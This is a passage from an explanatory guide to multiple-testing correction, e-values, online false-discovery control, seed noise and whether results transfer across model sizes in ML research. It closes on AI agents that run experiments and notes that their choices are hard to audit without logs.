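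Bonferroni suits a paper with a few claims, where one false claim would do serious harm. Benjamini–Hochberg is a better fit for a screen, where a few false leads among many good ones matter little. The standard guarantee for Benjamini–Hochberg assumes that the tests are independent or positively related in a particular way, which is hard to check when 20 hypotheses concern the same network.

### What counts as one family

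Both corrections depend on m, so the team has to decide which tests belong to the same group, which statisticians call a family. If the family is too small, the correction doesn't account for some of the tests the team ran, but if it includes everything the team has ever tested, hardly any result could pass.

*Ignored evident multiplicity harms replicability* (Zeevi, Astashenko and Benjamini, 2020) examined 100 psychology papers that other researchers had tried to replicate. The papers contained an average of 77.7 tests each, counting only those that a reader could find in the text, tables and figures. Eight papers corrected for some of their tests, and none corrected for all of them. One study of whether thoughts of cleanliness affect moral judgement made 140 comparisons and reported six p-values, all below 0.05. If there were no effect, we would expect about seven of the 140 comparisons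 to give p-values below 0.05. Two later attempts to replicate the study failed.

Another paper in the collection shows how much the choice of family matters. It had three analyses with seven tests each, and one result, which later replicated, had a p-value of 0.0172. In a single family of 21 tests, that result wasn't significant after Benjamini–Hochberg correction. Zeevi and colleagues used a hierarchical version, which first tests the three analyses and then tests the individual results within those that pass. All three passed, so the result belonged to a family of seven and had an adjusted p-value of 0.0172 × 7 / 3, or about 0.040.

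Zeevi and colleagues applied this method to 88 results. Of the 67 that remained significant, 31 (46%) had replicated, compared with only 1 of the 21 that lost significance. Correction was therefore good at identifying results that would fail to replicate, but more than half of those that remained significant failed too. The researchers chose the families after the replication results were public, which may make the method look slightly better than it is.

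For a small AI project, a workable rule is to put two tests in the same family if the team would have reported either one as its finding. In the invented project, the team could have written its paper about any of the 20 hypotheses, so the screen is one family of 20 hypotheses, each with six settings. If the team then registers new tests of three hypotheses and would publish any that passed, the new family has three members. The registration should name the family, because a smaller one is easy to justify after seeing the p-values.

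### Several analyses of one question

Unlike the 20 hypotheses, the six settings for each hypothesis all test the same question, so their results tend to agree. Bonferroni would be too strict here because it would correct for them as if they were six unrelated questions. The minP adjustment accounts for the agreement by comparing the smallest p-value the team found with the smallest it would typically find if there were no effect.

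A team could use it for a probe with six settings as follows:

1. Run all six settings on the real data and note the smallest p-value.
2. Shuffle the labels, so that any link between labels and activations is broken.
3. Run all six settings on the shuffled data and note the smallest p-value again.
4. Repeat the shuffling 1,000 times.
5. The adjusted p-value is the share of shuffles whose smallest p-value was at least as small as the real one.

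The adjustment will change little if the six settings nearly always give the same result, because the smallest p-value on shuffled data will then be about what a single test would give. It will be close to Bonferroni's if the results are independent.

Mandl, Becker-Pennrich and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing researcher degrees of freedom through minP adjustment*, tried 48 defensible ways of analysing hospital data on oxygen levels during brain surgery. When they replaced the real outcomes with random ones, at least one analysis was significant in 70% of samples of 100 operations and 76% of samples of 3,000. With 48 independent tests, the figure would have been 91%. The minP adjustment reduced the rate to the intended 5%, while Bonferroni was stricter than necessary.

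One well-known claim is that women who eat breakfast cereal before pregnancy are more likely to have boys. It had a p-value of 0.0034, but the researchers had tested many other foods as well. When statisticians shuffled the babies' sexes, a p-value that small turned up among the tests about 28% of the time.

Shuffling has to remove the effect being tested and nothing else, which is not always possible. Sums with a carry tend to have larger digits than sums without one, so shuffling the labels "carry" and "no carry" removes the link with digit size as well. A small adjusted p-value would then show that the network treats the two groups differently, but not that carrying is the reason. The method also needs a complete list of the analyses, including those the team tried and abandoned. It can't identify which of the six settings is right, and can show only that the best result is too good to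 be luck.

The invented project could combine the two kinds of correction by using minP to reduce the results from the six settings to one p-value for each hypothesis, then applying Benjamini–Hochberg to the 20 p-values.

### When a correction is the wrong tool

A team should correct for the number of tests if it picks a result because it looks good, but it doesn't need to if it plans a grid, runs every cell and reports them all. Vaccaro's simulation of anchoring had 2,430 specifications, so Bonferroni would require a p-value of about 0.00002 in each. That could tell us whether anchoring occurs somewhere in the grid, but the simulation was about how much the answer depends on the model and prompt. The useful summary is the range of results and the share that point in each direction.

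A team chooses the cells of its grid, so it also shouldn't treat them as a random sample. Suppose a probe beats its control by an average of 12 points over 120 cells, with a standard deviation of 10. The usual formula gives a standard error of 10 / √120, or 0.9 points, which looks very precise. But the cells may all use the same trained network, and adding 120 more with almost identical prompts would reduce the standard error by about 30% while teaching the team almost nothing. The team should estimate uncertainty from something it did sample, such as new networks trained from different seeds.

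Claims that require every test to pass don't need a correction either. The plan for layer 3 requires a gap of at least 15 points in each of five networks. Luck is less likely to produce five passes than one, so the extra tests make a false positive less likely. But if the team could claim success after a pass in any of the five, it would need a correction.

### Hypotheses that arrive one at a time

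Benjamini–Hochberg needs all the p-values at once, but a research project usually produces them over months. If the team repeats the calculation after every test, it may have to retract earlier findings. In the example with ten p-values, 40 later non-significant results would have removed four of the five findings. *Online multiple hypothesis testing* (Robertson, Wason and Ramdas, 2023) reviews methods that give a final decision on each hypothesis before the next one arrives.

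The simplest method, alpha-spending, splits 0.05 among all future tests in advance. A team could allow 0.025 for the first test, 0.0125 for the second, and keep halving it after that. The total never exceeds 0.05, but by the tenth test the threshold is about 0.00005, and hardly anything can pass.

Alpha-investing lets the team earn some of its budget back. The team starts with an amount of "wealth", pays a price for each test, and receives a payout for each discovery. In the original version, by Foster and Stine, a price of φ buys a threshold of φ / (1 + φ), and a discovery returns the price plus 0.05. Suppose the team starts with 0.05 and always spends half of what it has:

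- It spends 0.025 on the first test, which gives a threshold of 0.024. The p-value is 0.30, so the test fails and the team has 0.025 left.
- It spends 0.0125 on the second, with a threshold of 0.012. The p-value is 0.004, a discovery. The team gets its 0.0125 back plus another 0.05, and now has 0.075.
- It can afford to spend 0.0375 on the third, with a threshold of 0.036.

The payout is justified because Foster and Stine's rule controls the expected number of false discoveries divided by the expected number of all discoveries, a ratio closely related to the false discovery rate. Each discovery adds to the total, so the team can accept slightly more false ones.

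*On Online Control of False Discovery Rate* (2015) introduced LORD, which controls the false discovery rate itself if the tests are independent. Its threshold for test t is

α(t) = γ(t) × W₀ + (α − W₀) × Σ γ(t − τ)

where W₀ is the starting wealth, the sum covers the times τ of all earlier discoveries, and the γ values are fixed weights that shrink over time and add up to 1. The threshold therefore jumps after a discovery and then declines. Sargsyan (2025), in *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery*, gives an invented run with α = 0.05 and W₀ = 0.005, in which an AI system tries five ways to improve a classifier:

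| Test | P-value | Threshold | Discovery? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00009 | 0.00027 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.04784 | 0.00247 | No |
| 3 | 0.00001 | 0.00057 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.32467 | 0.00290 | No |
| 5 | 0.13846 | 0.00093 | No |

The weight for the first step is 0.0535, so the first threshold is 0.0535 × 0.005, or 0.00027. The discovery adds 0.0535 × 0.045 to the second threshold, making it nine times as high as the first. In a simulation with 2,000 hypotheses, Sargsyan found a false discovery rate of 41% when every test used a threshold of 0.05, and about 1% under LORD. The target was 5%, so LORD was stricter than necessary and probably missed some real effects.

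These thresholds are strict for a small project. A first hypothesis with a p-value of 0.001 would have failed. If the team can wait until its screen is finished, Benjamini–Hochberg will usually find more, while online methods make sense when the team has to act on each result straight away. Testing the most promising ideas first also helps, because early discoveries loosen the thresholds for later tests, but the team has to choose the order before it sees any p-values. If the team leaves a failed test out of its ledger, the thresholds for later tests will be looser than they should be.

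Testing all the hypotheses on one network raises a further difficulty. According to *e-GAI* (2025), the guarantees for alpha-investing and related methods hold only if the p-values are independent or positively related in a specific way, which is rare in practice. Newer methods avoid this requirement by replacing p-values with a different measure of evidence.

### Evidence as winnings from a bet

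An e-value is the payoff from a 1-dollar bet against the null hypothesis that has no expected profit if the null is true. Formally, an e-value can't be negative, and its expected value under the null is at most 1. If the bet turns 1 dollar into 20, either the null is false or the bettor was lucky.

Suppose a team suspects that a probe can tell which of two sentences is true. Under the null hypothesis, it is right half the time. The team bets 40% of its money on each pair, so a right answer multiplies the money by 1.4 and a wrong one by 0.6. The average of 1.4 and 0.6 is 1, so the bet is fair. In this run, the probe gets the third and seventh pairs wrong and everything else right:

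| Pairs so far | Right | Money |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.96 |
| 3 | 2 | 1.18 |
| 6 | 5 | 3.23 |
| 7 | 5 | 1.94 |
| 10 | 8 | 5.31 |
| 13 | 11 | 14.58 |
| 14 | 12 | 20.41 |

After 14 pairs, the team has more than 20 dollars and can reject the null hypothesis at the 5% level. As Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald (2026) explain in *E-values as statistical evidence*, if the null hypothesis is true, the probability that the money ever reaches 1/α is at most α, however long the game goes on. The team can therefore check the result after every pair and stop when it likes. It can also run another batch next month and multiply the results, provided it fixes each bet before seeing the data for that bet. The guarantee doesn't hold if the team plays several games and reports only the best one.

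P-values aren't reliable when researchers check results repeatedly and stop once they look significant. Sokolova and Sokolov (2026), in *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials*, simulated trials run this way with 20 checks and found a false-positive rate of between 13% and 15%, against a target of 2.5%. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) compares a p-value to a bet chosen after the outcome is known, and warns that it can exaggerate the evidence.

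The freedom to stop at any time makes the test less sensitive. If the team had fixed the number of pairs at 14 in advance, 12 right answers would have given a p-value of 0.006, which is much stronger evidence than just passing the 5% level. In the simulation by Sokolova and Sokolov, a betting method detected a real effect 72% of the time, compared with 86% for a conventional method designed for exactly 20 looks. The betting method did better than the conventional one when researchers monitored the results continuously.

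A low e-value is not evidence that the null hypothesis is true, because the bet may have been bad. With the 40% bet, the team's money shrinks in the long run unless the probe is right more than about 60% of the time. A probe that was right 55% of the time would have found something real, but the team would still go broke. The ledger would list the result as inconclusive. To show that an effect is too small to matter, the team has to place a separate bet against the claim that it is large enough to matter.

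### POPPER

Language-model agents can propose and run tests faster than people can check them, and Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, use e-values to keep the error rate under control. Their system, POPPER, starts with a broad hypothesis, such as "gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2". One agent designs a test of something that should be true if the gene has no such role. It sees the names of the tables and columns but not the data. A separate check rejects tests that aren't relevant enough. A second agent then writes the code, runs the test and returns a p-value, which the system converts into an e-value with the formula

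e = κ × p^(κ − 1)

where κ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. The system multiplies the e-values together, and accepts the hypothesis if the product reaches 1/α. Otherwise it designs another test, up to a limit. Despite the system's name, then, the agents are trying to falsify the null hypothesis. If they fail, the original hypothesis is unconfirmed but not falsified.

The run for ZAP70 took four tests, and its figures fit κ = 0.5. The second test's p-value of 0.0088 multiplied the evidence by 5.3, and the fourth's p-value of 0.00047 multiplied it by 23. The other two tests found nothing, and each halved the evidence, the largest loss possible with this formula. The final value was about 31, well above the 10 needed for α = 0.1.

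The researchers tested the system on 86 published findings from several fields and on two sets of hypotheses about genes. To create false hypotheses, they shuffled the columns of the data. The three figures in each cell are for the published findings, interleukin-2 and interferon-gamma:

| Version | False hypotheses accepted | True hypotheses accepted |
|---|---|---|
| POPPER | 10%, 8%, 9% | 64%, 58%, 59% |
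| Without the relevance check | 13%, 34%, 30% | 61%, 90%, 72% |
| Fisher's method instead of e-values | 31%, 26%, 17% | 74%, 80%, 65% |

The full system stayed close to its 10% target on all three. Fisher's method is a standard way to combine p-values, but it assumes that the tests are independent and that nobody decides when to stop based on the results. On the gene data, the relevance check mattered as much as the statistics, because the formula counts a significant result as evidence even if the test is irrelevant.

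The error rate also depended on the language model. Most of the results came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model. A smaller model of the same generation accepted 23% of the false published-style hypotheses and 78% of the false ones about interleukin-2. Among 128 failures the researchers examined, the most common cause was a misread p-value (36%), followed by a poorly designed test (28%). Nine biologists and statisticians had similar error rates to the system and took almost ten times as long, but nine people are too few to show that experts and the system are equally accurate.

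POPPER controls the error rate for each hypothesis, not for a whole list. Huang, Jin and colleagues acknowledge that if 90% of the hypotheses are false, more than 30% of those accepted may be false even at α = 0.05. That share would be higher with the system's actual settings. At α = 0.1 and a power of 0.6, a list of 100 hypotheses with 10 true ones would produce about nine false positives and six true positives.

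### A list of hypotheses tested by agents

*Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) deals with the whole list of tests. The researchers used AI agents to search for patterns in other models' behavior, such as writing longer recipes in French than in English, and let the agents judge whether each pattern was real. They then tried to replicate the patterns with 100 new queries each, and estimated that between 40% and nearly all of the agents' discoveries were false, depending on the search method.

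They then split the query budget in half. The agents used the first half to find patterns and the second half to test those patterns on new queries. An e-value version of Benjamini–Hochberg determined which patterns to accept. With K hypotheses, it accepts the k hypotheses with the largest e-values if the smallest of those e-values is at least K / (k × α). This works however the hypotheses are related, which suits a search where many of them overlap. The false discovery rate fell to around the 10% target, but the searches found 36% fewer real patterns on average.

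The procedure is a poor choice for a team that already has ordinary p-values. With the ten p-values in the earlier example and a target of 5%, accepting one hypothesis would require an e-value of at least 200, and accepting five would require five e-values of at least 40. The conversion formula with κ = 0.5 turns the smallest p-value, 0.001, into an e-value of 16, and no value of κ raises it above 54. None of the ten would pass, although Benjamini–Hochberg accepts five. E-values are worth the extra work when a team wants to add data as it goes along or doesn't know how its tests are related.

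The team must also state the largest number of hypotheses it might test. If it allows for 100 and tests 20, every threshold is five times as high as it needed to be. Madras and colleagues propose DISCO, a method that uses the number actually tested. To keep the results valid, DISCO stops work on a hypothesis once its e-value reaches a set level or after a set number of rounds. In the standard version, the agent that chooses the next hypothesis sees only rough bands of the earlier e-values and none of the target model's answers. DISCO found more real patterns than comparable methods at the same target rate. The restriction is awkward for human researchers, who usually get their next idea by looking closely at the last result.

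## From a screen to a confirmed result and a larger model

A statistical correction helps a team judge which results of a screen are probably not due to chance, but testing those results again gives better evidence. The second test can be more thorough than the screen because few hypotheses are left.

### Three stages

The team first screens ideas using one or two seeds and a lenient threshold, because a false lead that passes requires one more test, whereas people usually forget a correct idea that fails. In the second stage, the team freezes the configuration, registers a prediction for each idea that passed, and tests it on new seeds and new data. In the third stage, the team repeats the test on a larger model.

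Suppose a team screens 111 hypotheses, of which 11 are true, and its threshold passes 90% of the true ones and 20% of the false ones. About 30 findings pass the screen, 10 real and 20 false. If the confirmation has a power of 0.8 and α = 0.05, the team can expect it to pass 10 × 0.8 = 8 real findings and 20 × 0.05 = 1 false one. The share of real findings rises from one third to eight ninths, but the team loses two real findings. The calculation assumes that the confirmation doesn't reuse the screen's network or prompts.

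Working in stages also saves computing. If the screen takes one run per hypothesis, the confirmation takes 16 runs for each of the 30 findings, and all the tests share 16 baseline runs, the team needs about 600 runs. Giving all 111 hypotheses the full test would take about 1,800. But if the shared baseline runs happen to score low, all 30 findings will look better than they are.

### Why effects shrink at confirmation

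A screen's pass bar inflates the measured size of real effects that pass it, much as keeping the best of several results does. Suppose a change improves a score by 2 points, single runs vary with a standard deviation of 2 points, and the screen requires a gain of 3 points over a well-measured baseline. The change passes only if noise adds at least 1 point, which happens 31% of the time, and its average measured gain in those cases is 4.3 points. Confirmation runs count whatever their scores, so their measured gains will average 2 points.

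It is safer to plan the confirmation around the smallest effect the team would care about than around the 4.3-point estimate. A team that assumed a true gain of 4.3 points would calculate that five runs with the change and five without are enough, but that test has less than a 30% chance of detecting a true gain of 2 points.

### Measuring the noise floor

The noise floor is how much results vary when only the seed changes. To estimate it, the team runs the unchanged baseline several times with different seeds and takes the standard deviation of the scores. If five baseline runs score 71.2, 73.0, 69.8, 72.1 and 70.9, the standard deviation is about 1.2 points. The difference between two single runs has a larger standard deviation, 1.2 × √2 or about 1.7 points, so two identical methods will often appear to differ by a point or two.

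The number of runs needed in each arm (with the change and without it) depends on the true difference Δ and the standard deviation s. For 80% power at the 5% level, it is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (s / Δ)² ≈ 16 × (s / Δ)²

A team therefore needs about 16 runs per arm to detect a difference of one standard deviation, and about 63 to detect half a standard deviation. For two standard deviations the formula gives 4, but 6 is more realistic because a few runs give only a rough estimate of s.

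Some metrics vary more between runs than others. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of models trained to reason in Greek, one score varied by 7.7 percentage points across three seeds, while the share of reasoning in Greek was 100% every time. Given the paper's estimated standard deviation of 4.4 points for that score, a team would need about 12 runs per arm to detect a 5-point improvement.

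Keeping the data in the same order reduces the noise between training runs only slightly. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained a 300-million-parameter model five times under each of three conditions. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.0082 when both the initial weights and the data order varied, 0.0076 when only the weights varied, and 0.0072 when only the order varied. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) likewise found large differences in benchmark scores between 1.3-billion-parameter models that differed only in their initial weights.

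If repeated training is too expensive, a team can measure how much a score varies across the last few checkpoints of one run. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) tested this shortcut in *Signal and Noise* by training 20 models with a billion parameters each. Benchmarks that were noisier between checkpoints also tended to be noisier between seeds, with an R² of 0.82 for different initial weights and 0.86 for different data orders. This is good evidence that checkpoints can be used to identify noisy benchmarks, but it doesn't show that the two kinds of noise are equally large. A team should still repeat a few runs before relying on the checkpoint estimate.

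### What three seeds can show

Three seeds per arm is now a common compromise, and many large comparisons use fewer. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) cites two recent comparisons of models with 1 to 8 billion parameters that trained each method once.

With three runs per arm, the measured difference has to exceed about 2.3 standard deviations to be significant at the 5% level, and the true difference has to be about 3 standard deviations for an 80% chance of detection. Three runs also give only a rough estimate of the noise. The 95% interval for the true standard deviation extends from about half the estimate to about six times it.

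Large, steady effects still show up with only a few seeds. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter model on artificial symbol sequences before training it on ordinary text. Across three seeds, the extra step raised the average benchmark score by 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points. The baseline varied by 0.5 points, but comparing runs with the same seed cancelled much of that variation. On a grammar benchmark, however, the effect ranged from −0.3 to +0.9, so a single run could have shown either a small loss or a gain. Three seeds were enough to detect the average improvement but too few to support a claim about grammar.

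### Stating the model sizes a claim covers

A confirmed result applies only to the model size the team tested. A method that fails at 10 million parameters may need an ability that only larger models have, so the team should record "falsified at 10M" in the ledger and list the claim at 1 billion as deferred. The claim at 1 billion also stays deferred if the method succeeds at 10 million.

Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, provide a case where the size changed the answer. They looked for a direction in a model's activations that separates the times it gives up a correct answer under pushback from the times it holds firm. Their pass bar was an AUROC of 0.70, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. An earlier study of theirs had found nothing usable in two small models, so they registered a new one and tested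 eight models:

| Model size | AUROC | Status at that size |
|---|---|---|
| 1B and 1.5B (earlier study) | 0.548 and 0.582 | Falsified |
| 3B (Qwen) | 0.617 | Falsified |
| 7B and 14B (Qwen) | 0.778 and 0.720 | Supported |
| 8B (Llama) | 0.710 | Supported, narrowly |
| Above 14B | – | Deferred |

A positive control scored 1.000 in all eight models, so the instrument probably wasn't the problem at the small sizes. But the 8B and 14B results are close to the bar. The researchers also added four of the eight models after registering the plan, and they treat those four as exploratory.

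They then removed the direction. This lowered the rate of abandoned correct answers by 4.8 percentage points in the 7B model, with an interval of 1.2 to 8.3, and made no detectable difference in the 8B model. The paper concludes that a direction affects the model only where the probe is strong. That may be right, but the evidence for a contrast is weak, because removing the rejected direction from the 1.5B model lowered the rate by 2.1 points, with an interval that overlaps the 7B model's.

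They also predicted that in every model, pushback would turn more correct answers wrong than wrong answers correct. This held in the smallest Qwen model, where the ratio of newly wrong to newly correct answers was 5.0, but not in the largest, where it was 0.7.

Sometimes an average effect carries over to a larger model but its details don't. *Evidence-Type Competition* (2026) trained language models on data from simulated worlds and counted the worlds where a model got the direction of an effect backwards. One kind of training data produced many reversals at both 25 million and 1 billion parameters. At 1 billion, 14 of 44 worlds were reversed, compared with 3 of 50 for the comparison data. But the reversed worlds were mostly different at the two sizes. Results for individual worlds had a rank correlation of 0.87 between seeds at the small size and only 0.08 between the two sizes, so a claim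 about any particular world would not have carried over.

### Circuits in models of different sizes

Interpretability claims often name a layer or an attention head, and these details are the least likely to carry over to a larger model. Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, looked for the head that matters most for indirect object identification in six models. In the Qwen family, it was in layer 23 at 0.5 billion parameters but in layer 0 at 1.5 and 7 billion. In the Pythia family, it moved from layer 8 to 12 to 16 as the models grew. The two larger Pythia models have 24 and 32 layers, so the head is about halfway through both. A plan would have carried over between those two if it had given the head's relative depth instead of its layer number.

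Venkatesh attributes the difference between the families to Qwen's attention design, in which several heads share some of their weights, but acknowledges that the families also differ in training data and recipe. Layer 0 was also the critical layer for recalling facts in the two larger Qwen models, so disabling it may damage something that nearly every task needs. The control, a random head in a middle layer, couldn't rule that out.

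*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) is more encouraging. It found that the overall algorithm for a task stayed consistent across model sizes even when individual components changed, and that larger models used larger circuits. A claim about what the components do is therefore a better candidate for testing on a larger model than a claim about where they are. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) argues that components of two models must at least do the same job to count as equivalent. Models may also respond differently to steering even when the location matches. Agarwal and colleagues found that sign errors arose late in all five of their models, but they could barely steer one of the models.

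### The 2021 study of transformer modifications

*Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021) is the best-known check on whether improvements hold up outside the paper that proposed them. Narang, Chung and colleagues rebuilt more than 40 proposed changes to the transformer in one codebase and compared them with a baseline model of 223 million parameters. To measure noise, they trained each version five times for an eighth of the full training length. The baseline's loss was 2.182, with a standard deviation of 0.005.

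Most of the changes didn't help. Those that did were mainly small adjustments, changes that made the model bigger or slower, or inventions from the same codebase. Some clearly worked, such as SwiGLU, a different activation function, which lowered the early loss by 0.055, or 11 standard deviations, and has since become a standard component.

To check that it had implemented the other methods correctly, the team asked the inventors of 12 techniques to review the code, and the six who replied all confirmed that it was correct. Because each method might need its own settings, the team also tried 25 configurations of one method. The best reduced its loss from 2.40 to 2.265, still worse than the baseline. Narang and colleagues recommended testing a change in several codebases and on varied tasks, keeping hyperparameters fixed where possible, and reporting the mean and standard deviation of several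 runs.

### The same question at 1 to 3 billion parameters

In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with newer modifications. The paper lists 20 modifications, but one of them is the baseline. Each model had 1.2 billion parameters and was trained on the same 23 billion tokens with the same settings. The main measure was the average score on 12 benchmarks.

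Three baseline runs scored 48.20, 48.15 and 48.53, which gives a noise floor of 0.21 points. Most of the modified models had only one run. Of the 19 changes, six scored more than two standard deviations above the baseline, six scored more than two below it, and seven fell in between. After a Bonferroni correction, two improvements remained, Softpick and HybridNorm. The team then trained 12 of the changes and the baseline at 3 billion parameters. These are some of the results:

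| Change | What it does | Points gained at 1.2B | In standard deviations | Points gained at 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softpick | Sets small attention weights to zero | +0.93 | +4.5 | +0.95 |
| HybridNorm | Moves some of the normalisation steps | +0.67 | +3.2 | Training failed |
| QK-Norm | Normalises the vectors that attention compares | +0.53 | +2.5 | +1.39 |
| QK-Norm + GeGLU | Also changes the activation function | +0.34 | +1.6 | +1.69 |
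| AttnRes | Lets each layer draw on all earlier ones | −6.11 | −29.5 | −6.67 |
| SSMax | Scales attention scores by input length | −6.21 | −29.9 | Training failed |
| Sigmoid attention | Weighs each position independently | −16.12 | −77.7 | −18.03 |

HybridNorm shows why the third stage is worth running. It looked like one of the two best changes at 1.2 billion parameters, but at 3 billion, training collapsed with all three seeds between steps 2,800 and 3,500. Other settings might have prevented this, so the ledger entry should read "fails at 3B under the shared settings".

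The evidence for two improvements at 1.2 billion parameters is weaker than the paper suggests. The paper treats the noise floor as exactly known, but it was estimated from only three runs. Allowing for that uncertainty, a single run must be about five standard deviations from the baseline average to be significant at the 5% level, before any correction for multiple tests. Neither improvement reaches that threshold, though the largest declines easily do. Softpick has better support because the team ran it two more times. The new runs scored 49.05 and 49.31, so the effect barely shrank, and all three Softpick runs beat all three baseline runs. The p-value is 0.005, above the 0.0026 threshold after correcting for 19 tests. The gain is probably real, but it is less than one point.

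All seven promising changes that finished training at 3 billion parameters beat the baseline, by 0.9 to 1.7 points. Their order changed completely, with Softpick falling from first to sixth. Zhao and colleagues conclude that a test at 1.2 billion parameters can show whether a change helps but not which change helps most. That is plausible, but all seven comparisons use the same baseline run, so the successes aren't independent.

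The loss was a poor guide to two of the failures. Sigmoid attention's loss was only 2.4% above the baseline's and SSMax's only 3.0%, yet their benchmark scores were 16 and 6 points lower. AttnRes also scored 6 points lower, but its loss was 13% higher, enough to reveal the problem. Zhao and colleagues think sigmoid attention and SSMax make it harder for the model to focus on a single earlier word, and note that on a test that requires this, the score fell from 42% to almost zero with sigmoid attention.

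Another possible explanation is input length, which both methods include in their formulas. Every training text was exactly 1,024 tokens long, while most benchmark questions are much shorter. Sigmoid attention's average of 32% is also close to chance, which is odd for a model that predicts text almost as well as the baseline. Measuring the loss on short texts would help distinguish between the two explanations.

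### Predicting the winner from small models

Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, measured how often results from small models correctly predict which training data will produce a better large model. They trained 1,050 models on 25 collections of text, at 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters. For each pair of collections, they checked whether the one that produced the better model at a small size also did so at 1 billion. Results at 150 million parameters correctly predicted the better collection in about 80% of pairs, using roughly 2% of the computing.

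Guessing would be right half the time, and 80% accuracy across 300 pairs still leaves about 60 wrong choices. Many of those are probably close calls where the wrong choice makes little difference. Accuracy also depended on the metric. When the researchers scored the probability that a small model gave to the correct answer, instead of whether it chose that answer, several benchmarks became more than 80% predictable with 0.01% of the computing.

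Heineman and colleagues use a ratio to explain much of the variation between benchmarks in the share of correct choices. They divide the gap between the best and worst models' scores by the noise between the final checkpoints, having first divided both by the average score. The ratio's correlation with the share of correct choices was 0.79, while neither the gap nor the noise alone predicted that share well. A team can calculate the ratio from its screen before deciding which benchmarks to trust.

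Small models can also give misleading results because of their training settings. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that a slight change in the learning rate reversed the order of two datasets at 125 million parameters. Across 23 datasets, small-model rankings at a common learning rate often disagreed with those from carefully tuned 1-billion-parameter models. Training the small models at a very low rate made them perform worse but raised the rank correlation above 0.95.

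*Predictable Scaling* (Wesanekar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Meta screened changes on scaled-down recommendation models and measured the noise floor by repeating identical runs. For one model, only six of the 14 changes tested had full-scale effects above the noise floor. Those six ranked in the same order at both scales. Across all 14, the rank correlation was 0.755, because the order of the other eight was largely noise. For a much larger model, the raw small-scale results were off by about twice the noise floor on two of three measures, and the team had to extrapolate the training curves to get useful predictions.

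### One small size or a ladder

A ladder is a series of models of increasing size. In the *DataDecide* set-up, computing grows with the square of the number of parameters, so adding models with 40 and 80 million parameters to one with 150 million raises the total by only about a third.

Magnusson and colleagues tried eight ways of choosing between datasets by extrapolating from models of several sizes. None led to better choices than ranking models of a single size using the same amount of compute.

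A ladder of model sizes is more useful for judging how large an effect will be. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared optimizers, the algorithms that update a network's weights during training, at four model sizes. Inventors had claimed that their optimizers were 1.4 to 2 times as fast as the standard one. Against a well-tuned standard optimizer, the best were about 1.4 times as fast at 0.1 billion parameters but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. Testing only at the smallest size would have identified good optimizers but exaggerated their benefit to a large model.

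Wen and colleagues also found that tuning only the learning rate of a commonly used baseline could double its speed, as large a gain as many inventors had claimed for their own methods. This is a problem for studies with fixed settings, including those by Narang and Zhao and their colleagues, because the settings may suit some methods better than others. Tuning every method equally is fairer but takes many more runs, so the team should record which comparison it made. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) ranked the leading optimizers differently, probably in part because it used smaller batches. But it also found that some early advantages disappear. Optimizers that use only the sign of each gradient did well in small models but poorly at 720 million parameters.

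A ladder of model sizes can't reveal a change that begins above the largest size tested. In the study by Aamir and Bin Adil, a ladder that stopped at 3 billion parameters would have ended at an AUROC of 0.617, with little to suggest 0.778 at 7 billion. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) reports successes with small models, including one team that accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model with a thousandth of the computing, but also notes that experiments on small models can't establish by themselves that their results carry over to larger ones. If a project can't run the larger test, its claim should cover only model sizes up to the largest it tried.

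## When AI agents run the experiments

An AI agent is a language model that can run code, read the output and decide what to do next. The invented project, with its 120 combinations, might keep two people busy for weeks. An agent could finish it overnight and then start on another 20 hypotheses. If it tests 400 false hypotheses at the 0.05 level, it will find about 20 effects that aren't there, which is more than most small teams have time to check. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026), agents took a few weeks to produce notes, drafts and formal proofs in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science. Gusev and Bernal Neira estimate that they would need months to review it all fully.

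The choices behind a result also become harder to see. A researcher who drops a metric knows about it, but an agent's decision to drop one may be a single line in a transcript that nobody reads. AI Engineer's *autoresearch and automated experimentation* distinguishes a script, which automates a comparison that someone planned, from an agent, which selects its actions using what it has observed. A team can tell from a script's plan how many tests it will run, but may learn how many an agent ran only from the log.

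Keeping a complete log of an agent's work takes almost no effort, because everything the agent does passes through software that can record it. But developers often don't publish these logs. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined 24 systems in *Autonomous Research Agents* and found that 83% came with code but only 38% with the seeds or execution traces needed to repeat a run.

### Loops that keep or discard changes

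The simplest way to use an agent is to let it improve one number. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes autoresearch, a 2026 project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in which an agent repeatedly edits the training code of a small transformer and an automatic test scores each version. A basic loop of this kind keeps an edit if the score beats the best so far and otherwise undoes it.

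Such a loop keeps some edits even if none of them does anything. Suppose an agent tries 100 useless edits and runs each once. The first edit has a 1 in 2 chance of beating the baseline's score, the second has a 1 in 3 chance of beating both earlier scores, and so on. The expected number of edits it keeps is

1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/101 ≈ 4.2

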